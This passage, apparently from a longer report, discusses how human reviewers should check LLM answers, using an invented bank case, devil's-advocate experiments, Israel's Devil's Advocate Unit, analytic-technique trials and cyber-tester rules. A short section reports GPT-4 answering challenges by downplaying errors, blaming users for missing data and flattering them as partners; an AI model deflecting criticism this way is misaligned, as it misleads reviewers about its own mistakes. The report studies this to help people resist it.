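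This proves the third claim is false, but it does not prove that an attacker could get in, because the supplier may have switched off the faulty function. She records that the component is present, that the answer's conclusion has no support, and that staff should treat the 12 servers as exposed until the supplier shows otherwise. She adds the time of the scan, the names of the files and the person who must act. The check has taken 35 minutes.

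The analyst objects that the faulty function may be inactive. The objection is reasonable and the supplier can settle it, so the hold stays in place while they wait for a reply. At three o'clock the supplier confirms that the function is active and sends an update. Engineers install it that evening, and the next morning the reviewer searches the new inventory to check that the old version is gone.

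If the first search had found nothing, she would have recorded that she had failed to refute the answer and listed what she had searched. She would not have written "correct", because a scanner can miss a component that a supplier has renamed or compressed.

She then finds that the analyst used the software list because the bank's procedure required it, so retraining him would not fix the fault. The head of security changes the procedure so that staff use the server inventory for such questions, and takes responsibility for adding the contents of packages to the software list.

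Earlier answers may contain the same error, so the reviewer looks for tickets that analysts closed in the past six months because the list did not show a component. She finds 31, checks each against the inventory, and reopens two. Legal 500 reports that the OCC's framework suggests a similar search after an AI system harms customers, in which the bank identifies everyone affected and independently verifies that it has remedied the harm.

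## Assigned scepticism and genuine disagreement

The invented bank now has a reviewer whose job is to doubt the LLM's answers. Her colleagues know the bank pays her to object, so they may take her objections less seriously. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in small groups that had to reach a decision together. Israel's military intelligence service has employed professional doubters since the 1970s.

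A devil's advocate at the bank would make the best possible case that the payment servers were exposed, even if a scan had convinced her that they were safe. A genuine dissenter believes the opposing view and does not need to be appointed, as when an engineer remembers installing the faulty component and speaks up. An investigator is assigned to test the claim but not to take a side, so she may report that the answer is wrong, that it passed her tests, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

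The bank's reviewer is mainly an investigator. She searches for problems as a devil's advocate would, but if she finds none she says so, whereas a devil's advocate would have to keep arguing.

### Acting the part of a dissenter

The best-known experiments are by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. In the earlier one, each participant sat at a computer behind a partition and was one of four people deciding how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They chose among eight bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth had picked a case where she expected everyone to favour a low sum, and every participant chose one below $150,000.

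The messages that seemed to come from the other three people were scripted. Some participants read messages from three colleagues who agreed with them. Others read messages from one colleague who sincerely wanted high compensation. A third group read the same arguments, word for word, from someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original position, so the advocate seems to have led them to defend their view rather than reconsider it. According to the published abstract, quoted in the blog post *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?*, sincere dissent was also better at changing people's attitudes.

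Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether knowing a devil's advocate's real opinion would help a group. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with one member an accomplice typing from a script. Some groups did not know the advocate's own opinion, some knew that she agreed with the majority, and some knew that she believed what she was arguing. In other groups she dissented without being assigned the role of devil's advocate. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could, which the researchers counted and rated. Genuine dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference.

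The result for the advocate who believed her own case is hard to explain. She differed from the genuine dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to argue. She held the same view, everyone knew it, and she typed the same words. Nemeth argues that people do not engage with someone playing a part because they cannot hope to change her mind. The experiment measured the difference but did not test that explanation. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth compares real disagreement to "a smack on the head". Her article does not give the number of participants for either experiment. She extends her doubts to red teaming, which she considers another form of role-play, but neither experiment included a red team.

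### Looking for unwelcome evidence

A reviewer has to look for evidence that could contradict the answer, and *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) comes closer to that than a list of thoughts does. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into 67 groups of three. In some groups, all three people had already chosen the same option, while in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far each group favoured information that supported the option it already preferred.

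Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than a devil's advocate did. Confidence appeared to explain part of the effect, probably because people who have just learned that a colleague disagrees feel less sure and have more reason to read the other side's evidence. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from the advocate.

In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. A bank does this when it keeps paying for a failed computer system because it has already spent so much. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series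 of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both disagreement and an advocate.

The combination mattered in that experiment, possibly because the procedure gave people who already disagreed permission to keep objecting. The result alone cannot show that this was the reason, but if it was, appointing an advocate would help most where somebody has unspoken doubts.

### Experiments in which an advocate helped

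Older research is more favourable to devil's advocacy. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the results of experiments that compared devil's advocacy with unchallenged expert advice. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as showing that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. This is relevant to output review because often a single analyst, rather than a committee, decides whether to use an LLM's answer.

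*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) also found a benefit. In a hidden profile, each member of a group holds a clue that the others lack, so the group can find the best answer only by combining the clues. The bank's problem was similar, since the analyst had the security notice and the supplier knew what was in the package. *Devil's Advocates* (Roberto, 2012) reports that the groups had to solve a murder mystery, and that the researchers told one member of some groups to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently. Those groups reached better decisions than groups that talked freely.

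They also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the case. Waddell and colleagues warn that this could make a good decision harder to carry out, and they recommend the technique only for teams used to constructive criticism. They add that the benefit may shrink when the crucial clues are harder to combine.

Genuine disagreement helps with hidden profiles too. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members started with different preferences made better decisions than groups whose members all initially favoured the same inferior candidate.

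### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Schwenk and Waddell's team compared a devil's advocate with no challenge at all, while the experiment with 201 employees and managers also compared a devil's advocate with real disagreement. A devil's advocate can be better than no challenge but worse than a genuine dissenter.

That does not explain why Nemeth's advocates failed to produce more or better solutions, and the outcome being measured matters here. A murder mystery has one culprit, so researchers can count how many groups name the right person, but an award for pain and suffering has no correct figure, and someone who lists arguments on both sides has not necessarily come closer to the truth. Nemeth argues that dissent is valuable even when the dissenter is wrong, because it makes everyone else think more widely. That standard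 is reasonable for a group that needs ideas, but in output review a mistaken objection is a false alarm that may take up the analyst's afternoon.

Escalation is also an imperfect measure of good judgement. People who drop a losing project are often right, but sometimes the project would have recovered. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss how rational their groups' behaviour was. For a bank that wants to know whether an answer is true, the experiments with a correct answer deserve the most weight. They support using an advocate rather than no challenge, and show that real disagreement improves decisions.

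The advocates' instructions also differed. Nemeth's accomplice typed a fixed case for one side, while Waddell's advocates could choose what to question, which made them more like investigators. Roberto says the researchers did not observe how the advocates behaved, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from that freedom. He adds that in his other research, advocates were more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticised existing ones.

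Nemeth's experiments also could not show whether an assigned sceptic finds more errors. The researchers measured how the dissenter affected everyone else, and the dissenter, an accomplice following a script, could not discover anything. The bank's reviewer is useful because she searches the inventory and finds the component on 12 servers, and the files are there whether or not somebody assigned her to look. Opposing counsel in the Sullivan & Cromwell case found the errors even though they also had a side to take.

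Nemeth herself approves of one example of assigned scepticism. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital has decided to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and the writer must then answer questions about it. She told Schlitz that this is about as close as a firm can get to having a real dissenter. This is one anecdote, with no figures on the firm's results, but it suggests that assigning someone to doubt a decision can change that person's thinking, provided that she has time to do the work and must defend it.

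The experiments therefore give the bank more reason to worry about how colleagues will receive the reviewer's findings than about whether she can find problems.

### Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, had assumed that its neighbours would not start a war they could not hope to win. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended a body to challenge such assumptions, and Aman created what became known as the Devil's Advocate Unit. At about the same time, the director of the CIA was proposing something similar, without success. The unit's nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite appears to be true".

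The unit reviews the work of Aman's research division and writes assessments that argue against it. Its head reports to the chief of military intelligence, not the head of research, so he does not depend on the people he criticises. He can also send the unit's papers straight to senior decision-makers. Formally, the unit has much of the independence that the bank's review desk needs. However, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, reports that by 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a small number of reservists.

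On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian group Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Most of Israel's intelligence officers and political leaders had believed Hamas wanted quiet, but the head of the Devil's Advocate Unit disagreed. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12, reports that he challenged this belief four times that September. He circulated papers on the 21st and the 26th, spoke at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th, and made his case again on the 27th at a weekly debate in front of the chief of military intelligence.

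The report draws on a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, nearly two months after the attack, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. Hanauer and Connell describe the same warnings but rely on the same press coverage, so their account is not independent confirmation. Still, the letter gives exact dates and refers to papers that many officials would have received, which would make a false claim easy to expose.

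He predicted that Hamas "would soon launch a confrontation with Israel" because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery. The passages quoted in The Times of Israel include no date, place or method of attack. According to Channel 12's headline, which Hanauer and Connell cite in translation, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". He was right about Hamas's intentions and apparently about some of what it would do, but there is no sign that he foresaw an invasion by thousands of people.

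### Being right and being heeded

An organisation corrects an error only if somebody notices it, the news reaches a person who can act, and that person believes it and acts. In the Israeli case, every one of these steps failed, and the failures involved different people.

Junior staff had some of the most specific evidence. More than a year before the attack, Israel had obtained a Hamas invasion plan, which Israel called Jericho Wall. A sergeant in Unit 8200, Aman's electronic eavesdropping unit, noticed that Hamas was rehearsing the steps in the plan and warned several officers. Hanauer and Connell quote a lieutenant colonel's reply: "It sounds imaginary to me." Sentries who watched the border through cameras reported people examining the ground beside the fence and digging holes, at first once or twice a week and later every day. A senior commander threatened one sentry with a court martial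 if she kept talking about "nonsense".

These warnings did not get past the middle ranks. The sergeant had sent hers by email, outside any system that would have put them in front of other analysts. The Devil's Advocate Unit had a direct line to the top, and its papers reached everybody who mattered, but those readers did not believe them and nothing changed.

The sergeant and the sentries also complicate Nemeth's argument. They were genuine dissenters, and at least one of them persisted for months, but their sincerity did not protect them. Nemeth's participants sat behind partitions as equals, whereas these women were low in a strict military hierarchy, and some surviving sentries believe their sex also counted against them. Rank may matter more than sincerity when the listener can order the dissenter to be quiet.

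Researchers disagree about how much information Israel was missing in 2023. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *Between Two Failures*, a Hebrew comparison of 1973 and 2023, argues that Aman neglected important ways of gathering information and ignored good information it already had. Yossi Kuperwasser, in *The “Perfect Storm”*, another Hebrew analysis, blames poor judgement rather than missing information. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a false belief about Hamas could also have caused the neglect. Hanauer and Connell report that after heavy rocket fire in 2021, Israel shifted its attention to rockets and left only three people in its Gaza Division studying Hamas's ground forces.

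This also makes it doubtful that heeding the unit would have been enough. A general who accepted that a "confrontation" was coming might have prepared for rockets, but he might also have reread the sentries' reports and interpreted them differently. The unit's argument about what Hamas wanted and the junior staff's evidence of what it was practising would have made each other more convincing.

Hanauer and Connell think the unit's isolation improved its analysis by keeping it away from groupthink, but also made it easier to ignore. They recommend closer collaboration with the mainstream analysts. The risk is that people who work together every day come to share assumptions. It would be safer to give the sceptics everyone's raw evidence but keep their conclusions and reporting line separate.

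More staff might not have helped either. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any level of resources would have convinced leaders who did not want to be persuaded. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) makes the stronger claim that civilian leaders' beliefs and political priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. If that is right, no internal reform of the unit could have guaranteed that leaders would listen to it.

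### The reasons to ignore a professional sceptic

People who ignored the unit were not necessarily stubborn, because listeners have good reason to discount a devil's advocate. Suppose the bank's LLM produces 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A devil's advocate who must object to every answer will object to those 20 and to the 980 that are right. When a manager hears her object, the chance that the answer is wrong is still one in 50, as it was before she spoke. He learns nothing from her objection unless she supports it with evidence.

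Now suppose an investigator objects only when she thinks she has found an error. She flags 12 of the 20 wrong answers and, by mistake, 49 of the 980 right ones. An answer she flags has about a one-in-five chance of being wrong, ten times the 2% rate among all the answers, so the manager has good reason not to ignore it. She misses eight errors that the devil's advocate objected to, but her objections help the manager tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

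This cannot be the whole explanation for Nemeth's results, because people also discounted the advocate whom they knew to be sincere. It probably does apply to Israel. In 2008 the unit's then head reportedly said that its contrary assessment had turned out to be correct in few cases. A low success rate doesn't mean that the unit did its job badly, since its job is to argue for unlikely possibilities. But officials who had read years of such papers would have needed some way to tell a routine exercise from a real warning. Four warnings in a week may have been meant as that signal. The bank's reviewer can make the difference clear by writing either "this is the best case against the answer" or "I believe this answer is wrong, and here is the evidence".

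False alarms make listeners even harder to persuade. Some reports claim that Hamas first planned its attack for Passover in the spring of 2023 and called it off after noticing that Israeli forces had changed their positions. The Israelis then treated the earlier warning as mistaken. If the reports are true, acting on a good warning made the next one less credible. Reviewers of AI outputs have an easier job, because preparing for a model's error doesn't make it go away. They can usually show their colleagues the wrong answer and the file that disproves it.

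Suppose the LLM gives 100 wrong answers and the reviewer flags 60 of them. If staff act on only half of her findings, the bank prevents 30 errors. Raising her hit rate to 80 per cent would bring that to 40, while getting staff to act on 90 per cent of her original findings would bring it to 54. A bank that spends its whole budget on helping reviewers catch more errors may be improving the wrong figure, as the Pentagon's unfixed cyber findings also suggest.

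The power to hold an answer helps with this because it changes what happens when nobody responds. The Israeli unit could only write and speak, so if its readers did nothing, the official assessment stayed in force. At the bank, the ticket stays open if nobody responds, so it is the analyst who has to convince the executive who settles disputes. The hold forces the executive to make a decision, though not necessarily a wise one.

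Herzi Halevi, Israel's military chief of staff, ordered a sceptical look at the evidence on Gaza in the early hours of 7 October, which was too late. No earlier request of this kind from a senior Israeli commander is known.

### When nobody defends the answer

Applying this research to AI outputs requires extrapolation. In most of these experiments, participants already had their own preferences, having chosen a sum or an investment, so they had a position to bolster when someone challenged their judgement. When an LLM produces an answer, there may be nobody who cares whether it withstands a challenge, and the analyst could just run the question again.

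If so, an assigned sceptic might do better with AI outputs than in Nemeth's experiments, because she would meet less resistance. But a defender protects correct answers as well as wrong ones, so with nobody to raise points like the analyst's about the inactive function, a weak objection could be enough to get a good answer rejected. The bank would then have more false alarms without noticing.

The reply is that users soon adopt the output as their own. The analyst chose the question, supplied the software list, read the answer and pasted it into a ticket under his own name. By the time the reviewer calls, her objection sounds like a criticism of him, especially if he has already reassured his director.

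Research on sunk costs gives this reply some support. People often put more into a failing project to justify what they have already spent, and a common remedy is to give the next decision to someone who did not make the original one. *Vicarious Entrapment: Your Sunk Costs, My Escalation of Commitment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) questions that remedy. If people can become attached to a colleague's bad investment, they might also become attached to a model's bad answer. But the comparison with an LLM is loose, because a colleague is a person one can sympathise with and the paper concerns money already spent.

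The experiments on automation bias don't show whether people feel ownership of an AI's advice either, because someone can follow wrong advice without feeling that it is their own, and drop it as soon as a colleague points out the mistake. If analysts are only deferring to the AI in this way, a reviewer would need to supply the missing evidence, but if they feel ownership of the advice, the reviewer would need to get involved before they commit to it.

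A fairly simple experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give analysts the same wrong answer from an LLM, ask half of them to recommend it to a manager in writing, and then show everyone the same evidence against it. If the analysts who recommended the answer were much slower to change their minds, ownership would be a real obstacle. If they changed their minds just as readily as the others, the bank could worry less about bolstering and concentrate on finding errors.

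Until someone runs it, the bank can create some genuine disagreement, a precaution that makes sense either way. For its most dangerous questions, it can ask a second analyst to work out the answer without seeing the model's. If he concludes that the payment servers are exposed, he believes it and has reasons for it, so he is not just playing the role of a dissenter. Giving a model the critic's role would not obviously have the same effect. The second analyst needs evidence other than the software list and has to answer the question by hand, so the bank can do this for only a small share of its tickets.

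## The skills reviewers need

A second analyst who answers a question without seeing the model's answer is useful only if they can reach a better answer. Lists of the skills reviewers need usually include subject knowledge, care with sources and a good sense of their own certainty. These skills are all supposed to help reviewers catch errors, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

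### Subject knowledge and sources

Subject knowledge has the most direct evidence behind it. Experienced radiologists and residents followed wrong advice less often than beginners did, although wrong advice made even the very experienced radiologists much less accurate. At the invented bank, a reviewer who has installed payment software knows that suppliers bundle components inside packages. This gives her a specific reason to doubt the software list, which general scepticism would not.

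She should use this knowledge before she reads the model's answer, because people defer more to an AI when they see its recommendation first. After reading only the question, she writes down her own answer or, if that would take too long, the evidence that would settle the question. She then reads the model's answer, marks any differences, and finds the reason for each before she changes her mind. For the payment servers, she might write "search the files on the servers" and then notice that the model had relied on a list. The research on order makes this technique plausible, but it doesn't show how many more errors a reviewer would catch.

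To trace a statement to its source, a reviewer checks that the source exists, that it supports the statement, and that whoever compiled it was in a position to know. The bank's answer would pass the first two checks and fail the third. A citation review can still miss errors, as Sullivan & Cromwell's did, so the technique depends on someone opening every source.

### Missing facts and typical mistakes

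An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because there is no sentence to check. AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. Before reading an answer, a reviewer can list what a complete one should cover. If the question is whether to buy a small company, her list might include its debts, lawsuits, largest customers and pension obligations. She can then see if the answer leaves out the pensions. The list won't include topics she has forgotten, so it helps to ask someone from another department to add to it.

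She can also ask what would have to be true for the output to be wrong. She assumes that the answer has failed, lists several ways that could have happened, and looks for evidence of the most likely one. Planners call a similar exercise a premortem. In *The premortem*, Collins describes a 2016 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The researchers concluded that premortems were better for identifying risks. Observers counted how often team members raised new risks, built on each other's ideas or offered different perspectives. These are signs of a good discussion, but a team can raise many risks and still miss the most important one.

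Knowing how models typically fail should help a reviewer decide where to look. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers led by Esade Business School in Barcelona asked several LLMs for advice on a workplace problem. The models tended to favour whichever option best matched current management buzzwords, even when it did not fit the facts of the case. The researchers call this "trendslop".

A reviewer who knows the subject can test a model's advice by changing a fact that ought to alter it and asking again. Suppose a model recommends that a firm give its staff more freedom to make decisions. The reviewer could add that the firm has just lost money because junior staff approved loans without permission. If the recommendation stays the same, the model may have ignored the facts the first time. If it changes, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the original advice was right.

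General lessons about AI's faults seem to protect reviewers only weakly, since planted errors still misled the physicians trained in AI in Pakistan. A list of mistakes that the bank's model has made on the bank's own questions would probably be more useful, but someone would have to revise it whenever the model changed.

### Tests of structured techniques

Intelligence agencies have tried to turn good reasoning into procedures, which they call structured analytic techniques. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) after a career at the CIA. An analyst lists every possible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. She discards evidence that fits all the explanations equally well, because it cannot help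 her choose between them. Then she counts the evidence against each explanation and treats the one with the least against it as the most likely. Finally, she checks how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, reports the result, and notes which future events would change it.

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process". American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques since 2004, but the agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, with little testing.

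*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 50 intelligence analysts. Half were trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, while the other half could work as they liked. All of them judged which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures on how common each fact was in each tribe. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from these figures.

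The analysts who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were no more accurate than the others. Their estimates were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were also less consistent in how they reached their judgements. But ACH did help them tell which facts were useful, as their ratings of each fact's usefulness followed its real value much more closely than the other group's.

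A weakness in the scoring may explain why that didn't make them more accurate. Suppose one explanation has four pieces of evidence strongly for it and one strongly against, while another has almost nothing for it and one piece weakly against. ACH ranks the second explanation higher because it counts only the evidence against each one. In practice, most of the trained analysts counted supporting evidence too.

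Dhami and colleagues also summarise a trial with 191 law students, who read about a suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both looked mainly for evidence that could clear him, and the two groups reached similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the ACH table.

Dhami and colleagues tested the layout of the table used in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 161 university staff and students. The standard layout did not reduce confirmation bias, defined here as relying only on evidence that supported an explanation. Swapping the table's rows and columns did reduce it, perhaps because people find it easier to read across a row than down a column. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so ACH may be aimed at a problem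 that many analysts don't have.

A defender of ACH could object that real evidence is messier than a table of exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, partly addressed this objection by giving 227 people evidence that varied in source reliability and in the credibility of its content. Across six published experiments, ACH as a whole has improved judgement little or not at all, and it may sometimes do harm.

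Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that structured techniques force analysts to spell out their reasoning and examine alternatives. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* examined a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those using the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes, though some left their key assumptions unclear. It called for controlled experiments. In output review, a written record lets the analyst and the executive who settles disputes see what the reviewer checked, although well-documented reasoning can still be wrong.

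The bank should therefore not require ACH for every review. In *Expert Panel Synthesis (WIP)*, an unfinished study from Hunt Lab at the University of Melbourne, an expert panel similarly holds that rigour does not require one fixed procedure for every problem. The step worth keeping is asking whether a piece of evidence would look different if the answer were wrong. ACH seemed to make analysts better at judging this, and asking it led the bank's reviewer from the software list to the server inventory.

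### Judging one's own certainty

A reviewer who is 55 per cent sure that an answer is wrong should report it differently from one who is 95 per cent sure. Noticing doubt is not enough, as the early-stage radiology residents showed. A reviewer can write a percentage beside each judgement and later compare the percentages with how often she was right. If she was 90 per cent sure that certain answers were wrong, but only half of them were, she should lower her figures.

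A quicker check is whether her figures are consistent. In the trial of 50 analysts, the man belonged to exactly one of four tribes, so the four probabilities should have added to 100 per cent. On average they came to 154 per cent among analysts working freely and 177 per cent among those using ACH. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100, changing them as little as possible, the average error fell from 23 percentage points to 15. The adjustment took a little arithmetic and no training, and it worked better than ACH.

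A reviewer at the bank could do the same with possible causes. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a sales forecast is wrong because of bad data, a 50 per cent chance that it is wrong because of a bad formula and a 40 per cent chance that it is right, her figures add up to 150 per cent. She has counted some possibilities twice, perhaps because she forgot that both faults could be present. This check can reveal muddled reasoning, but not whether the data are bad.

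*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes using structured techniques together with forecasting methods. The most useful habit reviewers can borrow from forecasters is recording how often their judgments turn out to be right. But the bank will know how some of its answers turned out only if somebody goes back to check.

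### Resisting a persuasive reply

Walsh gives examples of how GPT-4 replied when the BCG consultants challenged it. Some replies called an error minor, and one suggested that the user had failed to supply the financial data. Others agreed with the user's assessment and used "we", as though the user and the model were partners. Walsh also reports the researchers' advice to train staff to recognise these tactics and to ask the model for neutral, academic replies.

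Practice may help reviewers spot bad arguments. In *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, participants became less persuaded by an LLM as the experiment went on, while human persuaders stayed about as effective. This decline could mean that participants got better at spotting bad arguments, or only that they trusted the LLM less, in which case they would also have started to reject good ones.

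A reviewer needs to resist pressure but still respond to evidence. Before she replies to a challenge, she can write down what would change her mind. At the bank, this might be a supplier's statement that the package doesn't contain the component. A longer explanation or an apology from the model would not count. The same rule works for arguments with colleagues, such as the analyst's objection that the faulty function might be inactive.

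### Writing a finding that people can use

A reviewer who writes clearly can prevent some of the inaction that the Pentagon's auditors found. In each finding, she should state which claim is wrong, the evidence against it, what could happen if staff rely on the claim, how sure she is, and who must do what by when.

Reviewers need to write findings that their readers can act on. An engineer can start work from "The vulnerable component is on 12 payment servers; install the supplier's update by six o'clock", but not from "The answer may be unreliable". The head of security may need a different version that leaves out file names and explains why customers' payments are at risk.

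### How cyber testers qualify

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) requires testers to explain advanced subjects clearly to both technical staff and non-experts. It also sets minimum experience requirements for the testers and the company that supplies the threat intelligence.

| Requirement under TIBER-EU | Red team testers | Threat intelligence team |
|---|---|---|
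| Smallest team | A manager and two testers | A manager and one other person |
| Manager's experience | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other members' experience | 2 years | 2 years |
| Company's references from earlier work | 5 | 3 |
| Core members' earlier assignments, combined | 5 | 3 |

Each company must also supply current CVs and copies of its certificates, carry insurance against negligence and misconduct, and have no conflict of interest with the firm being tested.

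These rules come from Article 27 of DORA. According to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, testers must be "of the highest suitability and reputability" and have specific expertise in threat intelligence and in penetration and red team testing. They must either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They must also provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of a test. CREST, a membership body for cyber security companies, adds that testers need professional indemnity insurance. CREST sells certification, so it has an interest in these rules.

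*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025; text published by Springlex, 2025) sets detailed criteria, including five references for external testers. The Commission warns firms not to assume that someone who can run an ordinary penetration test, often on a single system, can also simulate an attack on a whole organisation. If a firm can't find a provider that meets all the criteria, it may hire one that doesn't, provided the firm deals with the extra risks and the authority assesses the case.

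Britain's CBEST relies more on examinations. The Bank of England says it accredits the companies, which must also belong to CREST and employ people who have passed its exams. One qualification covers leading a threat intelligence team, another covers managing a simulated attack, including the risks to working systems, and a third shows that the holder is very experienced in attack techniques. Certified people sign off all major work. Testers must tell the regulator if a client unduly pressures them to report a good result.

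Many of these requirements exist because a careless tester could interrupt real payments. Meeting them is good evidence that a tester is experienced and safe to employ, but weaker evidence of how many faults the tester would find. A testing company could collect five references from satisfied clients after missing serious weaknesses in their systems, because neither the company nor the clients would know about the weaknesses.

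### A test for output reviewers

Output reviewers seldom need to touch live systems, so an equivalent qualification could focus on finding errors. An examiner could give each candidate 30 AI outputs in the candidate's own field, ten of them with known errors. One might cite a report that doesn't exist, another misread a real one, and another calculate correctly from out-of-date figures. Some should leave out an important fact, because a test containing only false statements would reward candidates who never look for gaps. Candidates would have access to records outside the model but would not know how many outputs were wrong.

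For each output, the candidate would state how likely it was to be wrong and write up any finding. The examiner would then send back a confident objection to each finding. Some objections would contain new evidence and others would only be better written, and a good candidate would change her mind only for the evidence. Finally, someone who had not seen the output would read her finding and say what he would do next. If he couldn't tell what to do, she would lose marks even if the finding was right.

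The 20 correct outputs matter as much as the ten wrong ones. If a candidate flagged nine errors and 12 correct outputs, more than half of her objections would be wrong. A candidate who flagged seven errors and one correct output would miss two more errors, but her colleagues would have much better reason to take her objections seriously. The bank might prefer the first candidate where a missed error could be disastrous and the second for routine work.

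Such a test would have to change as models change, since a reviewer who passed by spotting invented citations in 2024 might be poorly prepared for subtler errors now. A pass in one subject also shouldn't qualify a reviewer for another, because someone who reliably finds faults in security answers may be unable to tell whether a pension calculation is right.

### The US Army's red team school

The US Army tried to teach scepticism as a general skill at the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), its red team school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Red Team Thinking, a training company run by a civilian graduate, says the school's name was meant to hide its purpose from adversaries. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, the school grew out of a Pentagon review that concluded groupthink and rigid preconceptions had made American commanders slow to adapt in Iraq and Afghanistan.

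The magazine and the company both date its founding to 2004, while the U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006. The gap may reflect the time it took to begin teaching, because *Army pilot program graduates students* (Richmeier, 2006) reports that the first red team leaders' course graduated in May 2006.

The full course lasted 18 weeks and ran twice a year, mainly for officers from major to colonel. The UFMCS course description lists non-Western theory, world cultures and religions, critical thinking, case studies and a week of practical work. A later mission statement describes the core of the curriculum as applied critical thinking, cultural empathy, self-awareness and reflection, and ways to reduce groupthink. The school also taught shorter courses and trained people from other services, government agencies and allied armed forces.

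In 2020 Coffee or Die Magazine reported that the Army was moving the school's $2.5 million budget to other priorities as the armed forces turned their attention to Russia and China. Bryce Hoffman, the first civilian to graduate from the red team leader programme, called the school the gold standard for formal red team training. He had written a book on red teaming and sold training in it, so he was not a neutral judge. Neither his praise nor the Army's decision to cut the budget shows whether graduates found more faults in plans than other officers did. The Army could have tested this by giving graduates and untrained officers the same flawed plans.

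### Experts, generalists and rotation

The school's graduates were meant to be useful on any staff, whatever the plan was about. The argument for such generalists is that experts share their field's assumptions. A cardiologist checking an answer about the heart, for example, may hold an outdated belief that also appears in the model's training text. An outsider is more willing to ask a basic question but may not recognise a wrong answer, which is the argument for using experts.

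Ren and colleagues write that people who test AI by hand need both knowledge of the subject and a deep understanding of how to probe models. They cite research that found AI projects often limited experts and field workers to collecting data and gave them little say in decisions. Their participants were aged 20 to 35, and only one was an outside expert, who specialised in risk and crisis management.

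The evidence favours using experts to review factual outputs, because the clearest gains in resisting wrong advice came with experience of the subject. There is no comparable evidence for general training in scepticism. A generalist can still choose the claims to check, find the sources and make sure somebody answers each objection. The bank could let a generalist run the review desk and require an expert's judgement wherever a claim depends on specialist knowledge.

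There is a similar disagreement over how long reviewers should stay. Permanent staff learn the bank's systems and remember old mistakes, but they are prone to what Ren and colleagues call inertia. The ECB, like the CBEST regulators, strongly recommends changing provider between cyber tests, but it warns that frequent staff changes during a test can harm the test.

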